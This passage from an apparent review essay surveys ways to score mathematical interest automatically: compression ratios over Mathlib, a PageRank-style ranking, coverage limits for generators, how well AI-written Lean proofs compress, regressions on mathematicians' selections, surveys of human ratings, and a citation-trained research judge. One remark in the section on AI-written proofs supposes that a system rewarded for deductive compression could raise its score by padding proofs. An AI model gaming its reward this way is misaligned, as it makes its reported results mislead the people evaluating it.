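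Careful organisation probably explains much of the pattern. Aksenov and colleagues find the flat wrapped length unsurprising, since people split up definitions that get too long. A large software library would probably give similar curves. A stronger test would compare Mathlib with equally well-organised formal mathematics that nobody values.

The data support a weaker claim, that people need nested abstractions to write down the mathematics they value, since nobody could work with 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Compressibility is then something like a requirement for human mathematics, but the example with "and" shows that it isn't enough. It is also unclear which names account for the compression. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only the definitions in Mathlib as names, they got little compression, so theorems and lemmas seem to matter a lot.

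### Turning compression into a score

Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores that an AI system could use as it explores. *Reductive compression* measures how much an item gains from the names it uses:

T₀ = unwrapped length of statement and proof ÷ wrapped length of statement and proof

*Deductive compression* compares the proof with the statement, both as written with all the available names:

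I₀ = wrapped length of proof ÷ wrapped length of statement

If a theorem has a 20-token statement and a 600-token proof, I₀ is 30. If the two together unwrap to a million symbols, T₀ is about 1,600.

Both scores can be high for dull items. Mathlib contains the fact that zero is infinitesimal, which has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹. Its T₀ is therefore over 10³⁰, although it is a trivial special case. The definitions behind "infinitesimal" are deep, and that depth raises the score of anything that mentions them. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that T₀ could bias a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

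They describe a way to get almost any score for I₀. Consider the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this within the system, if it is sufficiently rich and consistent, takes at least about √k symbols. But the statement can be very short, because a few symbols can describe an enormous k. With k = 10¹⁰⁰, the proof needs roughly 10⁵⁰ symbols. Such a theorem exists for every k, and few people would find the individual ones interesting.

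Their remedy borrows from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Imagine a walker moving around the library. From item u, it follows a reference with probability α and otherwise jumps to an item chosen according to a score J, which is a weighted average of rescaled versions of T₀ and I₀. The chance of moving from u to v is

α × w(u, v)/W(u) + (1 − α) × J(v)/Z

where w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of all the J scores. An item's final score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

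Suppose two theorems have equal J scores and both cite only a lemma whose own score is zero. If α is 1/2 and the walker always jumps when it reaches the lemma, it spends a third of its time at each of the three items. The lemma then ranks equally with the theorems it supports, which seems about right. A consistency theorem that nothing else cites would get no visits through citations, though the walker could still jump to it often because its I₀ is huge. The rescaling matters a great deal because T₀ varies by many orders of magnitude. Without something like a logarithm, nearly all the jumps could land on a handful of items.

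Aksenov and colleagues have not tested this ranking, and they leave the comparison with human judgements of interest to later work. (Gangloff has tested how well simple features of theorems predict mathematicians' choices.)

### Compressing what nobody has proved yet

The scores above depend on how people have written mathematics so far. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, had earlier proposed judging a library by how small it is and how many provable statements it puts within a few steps, including statements nobody has proved yet. By this standard, a new theorem is useful to the extent that it improves the library. An ugly variant of a known theorem adds nothing, and joining twenty theorems with "and" saves no space because the result is as long as the twenty.

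This avoids rewarding a theorem only for shortening past work, as the usual compression objective for programs does. But someone must then decide which provable statements should count. Nearly all of them are junk, like the endless combinations of theorems joined by "and", and the counting argument suggests that no small library could shorten most of them. Some statements therefore need more weight than others, and choosing the weights requires much of the taste.

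Bengio and Whitammer recognise that nobody can compute the full objective. They suggest substitutes, such as counting how often and in what ways people use a theorem, or hiding part of Mathlib and testing whether a program trained on the rest can predict which statements are provable. Both reintroduce human selection, because people chose what went into Mathlib and which of its theorems to use.

They also expect useful theorems to be surprising. Before anyone tries to prove a statement, its expected surprise depends on how unsure the learner is. If the learner thinks the statement is 50% likely to be true, the expected surprise is one bit, and at 99% it is only 0.08 bits. But "the millionth digit of π is even" also scores a full bit for anyone who hasn't computed that digit, so surprise, like proof length, can give an isolated fact a high score.

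Barkeshli and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the compression paper, define a theorem's efficiency as the complexity of its simplest proof divided by the length of its statement. Efficiency is close to I₀, but padding a proof would not raise it. The simplest proof depends on what is already known, so a theorem's efficiency, like its difficulty, can fall when someone proves a helpful lemma, even though the theorem is just as important as before.

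Unlike the compression thesis, their essay allows that nothing in the structure of formal mathematics may distinguish the human part from the rest. Mathematics would then be more like art or engineering, shaped by human minds and the physical world, and an AI system would have to understand people to do it well. They suggest a thought experiment in which two groups of mathematicians can each ask an all-knowing oracle any question, but can't talk to each other. If the two groups ended up with similar mathematics, that would be evidence for a universal standard of value. One could try a modest version with separate groups of AI agents, although agents trained on the same human texts might agree for that reason alone.

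### Why exploring widely produces trivia

A program that learns mathematical value from examples has to guess which other statements are valuable. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which some valid statements are valuable and the rest are trivial. The literature reveals some of the valuable statements, one at a time. After each one, the program, called the generator, outputs a new statement, and it can use a perfect proof checker to avoid stating anything false. Its *coverage* is the share of all valuable statements that it eventually produces before the literature does.

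A simple example illustrates their main result. Let the valid statements be the whole numbers, and suppose the literature lists a particular third of the even numbers. The generator is given two possibilities for the valuable statements, either exactly this third or all the even numbers. Neither the checker nor the literature can show which is correct, because in both cases the checker accepts every whole number and the literature lists the same third.

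The generator therefore has to decide what to do about the other even numbers. If it states only finitely many of them and they turn out to be valuable, it misses almost all of them. In the worst case it also loses half of the recorded third to the literature, so its coverage is 1/6. If it works through them all, its coverage can reach 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. But if they turn out to be worthless, it has produced an endless supply of trivia. When the literature records a share α of the valuable statements, the best guaranteed coverage in examples like this is

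- α/2 for a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements, and
- 1 − α/2 for one that may produce infinitely many.

Trivial statements can still be rare. One generator that achieves the higher figure explores only in rounds whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), so it produces at most 1,000 trivial statements in its first million rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a system whose output is mostly trivial.

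The conclusion also depends on the generator never learning whether its guesses were good. In the example, a mathematician could settle the matter by judging just one of the disputed numbers. Li and colleagues make a similar point about examples of valid but worthless statements, which a proof checker never supplies. This seems a good reason to record what mathematicians reject as well as what they publish.

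In one structured case, the generator needs no trivia. The valuable statements are the numbers that are short to write using a certain set of names, and the generator has to identify that set. One candidate has names for all the powers of 16, the next only for the powers of 256, and so on, with each candidate accepting fewer numbers than the one before. A number counts as short if the symbols needed to write it number no more than about its base-2 logarithm, which is 12 for 4,112. Since 4,112 = 4,096 + 16, it takes two symbols with powers of 16, but 32 with only powers of 256 (sixteen 256s and sixteen 1s). Once 4,112 appears in the literature, the generator can rule out every candidate stricter than the powers of 16.

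Every candidate in the chain has a telltale number like this, so the generator can adopt the strictest candidate that fits the examples so far and will eventually be right. But the proof assumes that the literature will eventually list every valuable statement. Li and colleagues leave open what happens when it lists only some, which is the realistic case and the one in which trivia became unavoidable above. They also treat value as a yes-or-no property, so the model can't distinguish a modest lemma from a theorem that changes a field.

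### How well AI-written proofs compress

With OpenAI's large release of Lean proofs, researchers can ask whether AI systems use compression as people do. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 randomly chosen projects from that release with Mathlib, using the same version of Lean for both. It also includes three smaller collections by other AI systems and two human research projects written to prove particular results.

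He looked at the intermediate claims that authors state and prove inside a proof. One can remove such a claim by copying its proof to each place that uses it. If the claim's proof has size p and the main proof uses it u times, stating it once saves space only when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

So a claim with a single use makes the proof longer, just as a single-use function lengthens a collection of programs.

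By this measure, intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those in the human research projects. But 47% of OpenAI's proofs contain intermediate claims, compared with only 17% of Mathlib's. Among the proofs that contain them, 85% in OpenAI's release and about three quarters in Mathlib are larger as a result, so most of the gap between the two comes from OpenAI's model stating intermediate claims more often. A claim that is used only once can also make a proof easier to follow, and most of the claims in Mathlib are used only once.

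*Realised compression* measures how much of the available saving an author obtains. Let S be the size of a proof after removing all its intermediate claims. Let A be its size with the best selection of the author's own claims, and G its size after naming every repeated piece that is worth naming. The realised share for a collection is

sum of log₂(S/A) ÷ sum of log₂(S/G)

If S is 800, A is 400 and G is 200, the author has obtained one of the two available bits, or 50%. The second column below covers only proofs that do not call *automation*, Lean commands that find part of a proof by themselves.

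| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% |

Automation matters because its commands write long, repetitive passages into the finished proof, and authors can't name pieces inside them. Long proofs might also be harder to organise, so Aryal compared proofs of similar size. Mathlib still realised a larger share in every size group from 30 steps up. If you pick one project at random from each collection, OpenAI's has the lower realised share about 75% of the time, or 64% without automation.

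Several of Aryal's first impressions did not hold up when he checked them. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, mostly because they call more automation. They also seemed slightly more compressible through their own claims, but this difference disappeared when he excluded automation. With 67 projects, OpenAI's proofs seemed to save more than Mathlib's by reusing whole lemmas within a project, but with 94 the difference was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than Mathlib's do, but so do the human research projects.

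The potential savings are also small. Based on Aryal's averages, naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 5% beyond what its own claims can save. Aryal's method also counts only identical pieces, so it can't detect a missing lemma that would cover many different cases, as mathematicians' lemmas usually do. It therefore measures tidiness better than the ability to find abstractions.

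Much of the explanation is probably a lack of reward for tidiness. A proof checker accepts a repetitive proof as readily as an elegant one, while Mathlib's reviewers ask for changes. Review can't fully explain the difference, because the human research projects did nearly as well as Mathlib on proofs without automation. People also have to type and read their proofs, which gives them a reason to avoid repetition even without review. Models can also write short proofs. Aryal cites an early language-model prover for Lean that found many proofs shorter than Mathlib's, and a later system, ProofOptimizer, that learned to simplify proofs and more than halved their length on competition problems.

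Untidy proofs also distort the compression scores, because needless claims lengthen a proof and so raise the I₀ of the theorem it proves. A system rewarded for high I₀ could increase its reward by padding its proofs. Rewarding short proofs instead would remove that incentive, but it could also teach a model to delete repetition without finding any ideas worth reusing. To test whether a model has learned taste or only tidiness, one could train a prover to write compact proofs and then check whether the lemmas it names help with theorems it has not seen.

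## Learning from the results mathematicians single out

Gangloff starts from mathematicians' own choices rather than from compression. Mathematicians often single out results, for instance by naming them or stating them in a paper's introduction, and a program can learn from the record of these choices. Gangloff combines several measures into one score, as HR did, but estimates the weights from these choices, whereas HR's user had to set them.

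### Three records of mathematicians' choices

The main data are 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib. Each theorem gets three yes-or-no labels.

- *Main results.* Mathlib's contributors begin many files with a summary, and 3,205 theorems appear there under a heading such as "Main results".
- *Curated lists.* Four lists that accompany Mathlib link to 414 theorems. One list covers an undergraduate curriculum, and another is Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems.
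- *Named theorems.* Comments in the code call 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The automatic search for names also picked up phrases like "Key technical lemma", so Gangloff repeated the analysis with the 1,098 results named after a person. The conclusions were the same.

The labels overlap very little. Of the theorems that are main results or on a list, only about 3% are both. A pattern that appears in all three labels therefore probably doesn't come from one group's habits. A missing label is weaker evidence than a present one, because contributors may have overlooked a good theorem or never written a summary for its file.

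Gangloff describes each theorem with 15 *ex-ante* features, which are available as soon as someone has stated and proved it. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how improbable it is under a language model. Others concern the proof, including its length relative to the statement, the number of subfields it draws on and how evenly, and its depth (the longest chain of results beneath it). *Ex-post* features, such as the number of later proofs that use the theorem, can only be measured later. The program converts each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so it compares theorems in algebra only with other theorems in algebra.

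### Scoring one theorem

The model is a logistic regression:

chance of selection = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + score)), where score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the value of a feature, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is that feature's weight. The constant b reflects how common selection is overall. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for the labels.

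The table scores two invented theorems. The weights are real, and come from a version of the model with only five features.

| Feature | Weight | Theorem A | Adds to A | Theorem B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.34 | +1.0 | 0.34 | +1.7 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 0.46 | +1.5 | 0.69 | +1.0 | 0.46 |
| Hypotheses | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread over subfields | 0.16 | +1.0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
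| Statement length | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1.10 | | 1.04 |

Theorem A's score multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.10, or about 3. About 1.4% of the theorems are main results. If an average theorem has that same chance of being selected, Theorem A's chance is about 4%.

Theorem B has the more extreme ratio, but A scores slightly higher because it is deeper and draws on more subfields. Using percentiles also limits how much any one feature can affect a score. Even the theorem with the highest ratio in its subfield is only about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the ratio can add at most 0.6. A theorem about the millionth digit of π would get that 0.6, but its other features would probably add little.

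Gangloff separates shared taste from individual taste by writing each group's weights as w₀ + δ, where w₀ is the same for every group and δ is the group's own deviation. A penalty keeps δ small unless the labels clearly support a larger deviation. If one group's weight for the ratio is 0.2 higher than the shared weight, Theorem A's score rises to 1.30 and B's to 1.38, so this group would rank B first.

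### What predicts a selection

Gangloff measures each score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the learned weights, the test theorems always come from files left out of training.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
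| Later use | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Depth | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model judge, shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ex-ante features and judge | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The combined features predicted clearly better than any single one. Depth predicted all three labels better than the ratio did, which fits Hardy's view that significant ideas are deep and that depth differs from difficulty. Gangloff also tested difficulty by giving a prover 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. It proved 8% of the selected theorems and 38% of randomly chosen ones, so selected theorems tend to be harder. But difficulty alone was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

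Knowing how much later proofs use a theorem added almost nothing to the ex-ante features (at most 0.003). This is plausible because proofs constantly use small facts, such as a² ≥ 0, that nobody would call a main result. The finding is encouraging for systems that explore, which have to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

An AUROC of 0.78 is far too low to pick out the main results. In a subfield with 10,000 theorems, about 135 would be main results, and the average main result would rank below more than 2,000 unlisted theorems. A score like this can help decide what to look at first, but a person or another method has to make the final choice.

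The model judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 language model that rated each theorem from 0 to 9 with the name hidden. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, Gangloff also gave it the proofs, and it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff explains that the judge has learned which results people teach and survey, which the features can't record. A current model might well beat the features on all three labels, so the tie may hold only for judges of that generation.

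On informal mathematics the features did much worse. Gangloff took 20,144 papers posted on arXiv between 2010 and 2018 and predicted which results each paper stated in its introduction. Features of the statement scored only 0.53, features of the proof 0.63, and the judge 0.67. One reason is that informal proofs leave most of their dependencies implicit, so the program can't measure their full depth. The task is also harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems and propositions, whereas the Mathlib comparison includes many minor lemmas.

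### How much of the taste is shared

With only the shared weights, the AUROC for main results is 0.758. Adding the contributors' own deviation raises it to 0.783. Since 0.5 is guessing, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the signal. The corresponding figures are 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

These percentages are slightly inflated because each group's labels helped determine the shared weights. A stricter test is to learn weights from one label and use them to predict another. The same calculation, applied to the AUROCs Gangloff reports for this test, gives between 73% and 95%. The lowest figure is for weights learned from named theorems and used to predict main results. So a good deal of taste is shared, but people who write summaries and people who name theorems seem to value somewhat different things.

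Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted its selections slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together, probably because a single subfield has fewer examples, which makes the weights noisier. This limits how large the differences between subfields can be, at least in terms of these 15 features, but it doesn't rule out differences between, say, algebraists and probabilists.

Individual mathematicians' tastes differ slightly but consistently. Gangloff took the 500 most prolific authors in a larger set of arXiv papers, split each author's papers into two halves, and used each half separately to estimate the author's deviation. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers in the same category. Knowing an author's deviation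 improved the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

### Fame and convention

The obvious objection is that the program has learned which theorems are famous, or how people write library files. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the language models, but a model can recognise a famous statement without its name. One of the ex-ante features is how improbable the statement is under a general language model. Ranking theorems by this feature alone, with the most predictable first, gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for both curated lists and named theorems, nearly as good as ranking by depth. Famous theorems appear in many of the texts these models are trained on, so the feature may partly measure fame. It has almost no relation to which theorems contributors mark as main results, so the objection is weaker for that label.

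In one check, Gangloff trained a model on the curated lists as they stood at each of four dates between January 2024 and July 2025. The model then ranked the theorems that were in Mathlib but not on the lists at that date, of which between 46 and 133 were added later. The features reached 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. The features did slightly better when Gangloff kept only theorems whose text had not changed since the relevant date, so later editing doesn't explain their success. But the additions included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous long before they were listed, so the check addresses hindsight about the library but leaves the question of fame open.

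A better test uses 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the language models in the study. If the judge had relied on memory of the papers, it should have done worse on these. Instead it scored 0.70, up from 0.67 on the older papers, and the features improved from 0.53 to 0.59. Gangloff attributes the improvement to the older files, which often lacked parts of the papers. This difference could hide a small effect of memory, but most of the judge's ability doesn't depend on having the papers in memory. Weights learned from the older papers also predicted authors' choices in the new papers almost as well as weights fitted to those papers (0.587 against 0.590).

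Researchers have used citations to train judges of research ideas, and later citations also provide another check here because other people choose them. Gangloff found 4,244 papers in which later authors had cited some results by number but not others. The features and the judge together predicted which results were cited with an AUROC of 0.60. The original authors' choices of which results to put in the introduction, and which to call theorems rather than lemmas, reached 0.63. Adding the features and the judge to these choices raised the AUROC by 0.025. So the score adds a little information about which results other mathematicians will need, beyond how the authors presented them.

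By convention, main results tend to come at the end of a file, but telling the model a theorem's position improved its predictions by at most 0.01. Documentation matters more. When Gangloff compared only theorems that have a comment in the code, the AUROCs fell by 0.05 to 0.08, so the earlier figures partly reflect the difference between theorems that someone thought worth a comment and those without one.

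### Definitions show their worth in use

The method mostly fails for definitions. Mathlib's file summaries also list main definitions, which make up 2,735 of the 43,306 human-written definitions. The ex-ante features predict which definitions are listed with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.68 for later use. The judge (0.55) and the weights learned from theorems (0.52) are both close to chance.

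Ex-ante features barely distinguish the primes from the numbers with exactly 17 divisors, for example, because the two definitions are almost equally long and use the same earlier concepts. In a model fitted to both ex-ante features and later use, later use has a weight of 0.02 for theorems and 0.69 for definitions.

Gangloff also tried to predict which of the 7,577 definitions that Mathlib had in July 2024 would be among the most used tenth in the current version. The ex-ante features added nothing to a model that already included how much people used each definition in 2024. When the aim was to predict which definitions would grow most in use, the features added at most 0.013, which could be noise.

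This is a serious limit for a machine meant to invent abstractions, because it would have to judge them before anyone had used them, as Bessis did with his two definitions. Better features might help. The ones in this study came from work on theorems, and none measures which new questions a definition lets mathematicians ask. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally, trying to prove things with them, and judging them by the results. That seems sensible, but it means spending computation on many definitions that turn out to be worthless.

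### Close variants and a leak

A mathematician also has to decide which version of a theorem to state. To test this, Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 selected theorems, including special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial changes. Lean checked that the variants made sense, and Gangloff kept those that a prover could prove. A typical group contained the original and five variants. The program had to rank the original first, using weights learned from other theorems and their variants.

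At first this seemed to work. With trivial variants removed, the program chose the original in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice. With all variants included, it did so in 55% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice.

But nearly all of this came from features that measured how well a statement followed from the preceding text in its file. Suppose a file proves three lemmas about sums of two squares and then a theorem about which primes are sums of two squares. The author wrote the lemmas to prove that theorem, so a language model that has read them will assign the theorem a higher probability than a variant about sums of three squares. A system choosing among its own new statements would have no preceding text of this kind, because nobody would have decided yet which statement the file should lead up to.

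Without these features, success fell from 55% to 33%, about the same as the judge's 34% on the same groups. Even the remaining gain over chance seems to come from patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. Gangloff trained the program on all but one type of variant and tested it on the missing type, after also removing features that counted a statement's arguments. In pairs of one original and one variant, where guessing would give 50%, the program chose the original over weaker versions 55% of the time, over generalisations 56% of the time, and over special cases only 16% of the time.

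The test assumes that the original is the best version. Mathematicians may never have considered some of the variants, and a few could be improvements. Using statements that people considered and rejected would make the test fairer. Still, a program has learned only part of what a mathematician does if it can find the important theorem in a file of lemmas but can't choose the theorem's best form.

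### Asking people directly

Selections don't record anyone's reasons, so they are worth comparing with studies in which researchers ask people for theirs. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with some university mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Most of the study's 18 problems were taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person spent at least a minute thinking about each of ten problems, then rated how interesting and how difficult they were from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

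The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the participants were split randomly into two halves, one half's averages accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. However, there were only 18 problems, and one of them was a control, "What is 28 + 13?" If the control counted towards the result, it would have inflated the agreement, because almost everyone finds it dull.

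Averages can also hide disagreement. If two people rate a problem 20 and 80 and a model rates it 50 both times, the averages match, though every rating is 30 points off. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one would have to move a model's ratings to reproduce the spread of people's ratings. This distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the participants and ranged from 12.4 to 21.9 for individual models. Mistral 7B had the smallest distance of any single model, though it was one of the weakest in the study. Its distance rose to 19.0 when they made its sampling less random, so its ratings may simply have been erratic in a way that resembled human variety. For a pool of four models, the distance was 9.1.

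The models' ratings of interest and difficulty also tended to track each other closely. For most models, one rating accounted for over 80% of the variation in the other, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. Noise could explain some of that gap, since each person gave one rating where a model gave 20. Still, using a model judge to correct a reward for difficulty calls for care, because the judge's ratings may partly measure difficulty again.

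The model judges' agreement with people on problems written by people didn't carry over to problems written by models. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate some of the rest. The participants found many of them fairly interesting, and each model's problems averaged about 60 out of 100. But the best model judge had a correlation of only 0.34 with these ratings, which was not statistically significant. The new problems may have been more alike than the original 18, which would lower any correlation. Still, a system that chooses among its own proposals has to judge problems written by a model, and these results give little sign that the judges could do that.

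In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated past Olympiad problems and gave reasons. Their most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. This is almost the reverse of the weights Gangloff found, which favour long, deep proofs. The two results are compatible, because a good contest problem has to be solvable in an afternoon with school mathematics, while a main theorem often combines the results that came before it. But a score learned from one kind of mathematics could be very inaccurate for another.

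Experts' opinions of theorems are harder to find. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, planned a series of surveys of mathematics teachers and researchers. In the first, each expert would name at least five interesting theorems in geometry and five uninteresting ones, with at least five adjectives to explain each choice. In the second, different experts would say whether the theorems on a list are interesting and rate how much each suggested characteristic contributes. Gangloff, Quaresma and Graziani (2026) analysed survey answers and found six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance.

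Gangloff's features cover depth and, crudely, surprise and simplicity, but not beauty or historical importance. However, the fitted weights provide a way to trade one feature off against another, which a list of dimensions alone doesn't. Researchers could combine the approaches by showing experts pairs of theorems that are similar in most respects but have different scores, and asking which theorem is more interesting and why.

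Quaresma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-generating program, whether it finds interesting theorems. They conclude that programs can at best approach the task with heuristics. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what a program accepts or produces. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 7, but recognising a 7 once printed is easy. The result therefore has very little bearing on whether a machine can learn to judge a particular theorem.

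### Does agreement make taste objective?

Gangloff distinguishes objectivity from agreement among people who have learned to value the same things, and treats a shared taste as more objective the more widely it holds. Two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, can test how widely the taste learned from Mathlib holds, because different communities built their libraries using different systems of logic. With five features, the shared weights from Mathlib had an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting which of Metamath's theorems are on the list of 100 famous theorems, compared with 0.78 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. For HOL Light the figures were 0.69 and 0.74, based on only 27 listed theorems.

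This is weaker evidence of objectivity than it might appear, because all three libraries use Wiedijk's list and so did not choose their theorems independently. The test shows that famous theorems still look similar after people have rewritten them in another system. When the choices differed, the agreement disappeared. Many of Metamath's named results that are not named after a person are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and Mathlib's weights tended to rank these below unnamed theorems (0.42).

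So agreement among today's mathematicians doesn't show that their taste is objective. They learn from overlapping textbooks and know the same famous theorems, and even strong agreement could result from that education. Better evidence would have to come from communities that developed mathematics separately, as in Barkeshli and colleagues' thought experiment with the oracle, but there are no such communities to study.

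A system that works for mathematicians may not need objective taste. The shared weights are a reasonable starting point for ranking finished theorems, and a user's own choices could adjust them. But comparing communities would not reveal a bias they all share. Gangloff mentions that a theorem may get into a curriculum because it is easy to state and prove in class. If every mathematical community teaches such theorems, a program that learns from what the communities agree on will treat ease of teaching as part of a theorem's value.

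## Training and testing taste in research ideas

Gangloff trained on a few thousand theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Citations are a much larger record of choices, and they cover every science. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (March 2026, since revised), Tong, Li and colleagues used citations to train two language models, one to judge research ideas and one to propose them. They call the method *reinforcement learning from community feedback* because the reward comes from what researchers already do, so nobody has to hire raters.

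They treat taste as a matter of long-term impact, and define the impact of a paper p as the citations it can expect to receive over all future years:

impact(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe this sum, so the citations a paper has received so far serve as a proxy.

### A judge trained on citations

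Some fields cite more than others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Tong and colleagues therefore compare papers only within the same subfield and a similar period. If the two papers have c_hi and c_lo citations, the pair enters the training data only if

c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) ÷ c_hi ≥ 0.3

A pair with 40 and 28 citations just qualifies, but 40 and 30 are too close. This method produced 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. About 83% are in physics and only 4% in mathematics.

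The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning, and answers which paper has more citations. In training it answers each question eight times, and an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ their standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Like STP's prover, it learns from questions it sometimes gets right.

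Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers outside the training data. These pairs have larger citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the more-cited paper's count. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Judge | All fields | Mathematics | Papers from 2025 |
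|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.1 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 77.3 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7 | 79.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.7 | 89.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6 | 84.8 | not reported |

Training clearly helped both Qwen models. The larger one scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI. That difference is probably within the noise for 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). So a strong general model can predict citations about as well without this training.

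Some of the improvement may also come from answering more consistently. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably tended to choose papers by their position or failed to give a usable answer. Training that fixes these problems raises the score even if the model learns nothing about research.

These figures aren't comparable with Gangloff's AUROCs, because Tong and colleagues left out all the pairs with similar citation counts, which are the hard ones.

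### What the judge seems to have learned

The last column of the table is evidence that the judge isn't just remembering which papers became famous, because the training papers all date from 2024 or earlier. A stricter test uses 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of the underlying Qwen models. On those pairs, the larger model improved from 69.6% to 81.4%.

The judge might also recognise famous groups by their topics or writing style, even though it never sees authors' names. Tong and colleagues therefore collected 541 pairs of papers in which both are by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subfield. They also collected 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts, to control for fashionable topics. Training still improved both Qwen models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these two sets, so neither the author nor the broad topic can explain most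 of the gain.

The judgement also carried over to other fields, though less well. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30B model only on computer science, its accuracy rose by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 when they trained it on all fields. Computer science makes up only about a tenth of the data, so the smaller training set may explain some of the gap. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the judge trained on all fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, which is nine more pairs judged correctly.

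It also got better at predicting which of two papers reviewers at a machine learning conference would score higher, from 76.8% to 88.5%. That test was easy, since the median gap between the two scores was about 6 points on a ten-point scale. But reviewers score a paper before it has had time to collect many citations, so the judge has learned something that both reviewers and the researchers who cite papers respond to.

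It is much less clear that the judge has learned to recognise *long-term* impact. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. They acknowledge that some papers take years to become influential, and a judge trained on early counts would learn to rate such papers low.

An abstract also usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge has learned to assess finished work from a summary of its results. That is easier than assessing an untried idea, which the same judge must do when it is used to train an idea generator.

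### A tournament of ideas

The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. No correct answer exists to compare it with. Tong and colleagues therefore have the generator write several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. If there are G ideas, the reward for each is its win rate:

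reward = wins ÷ (G − 1)

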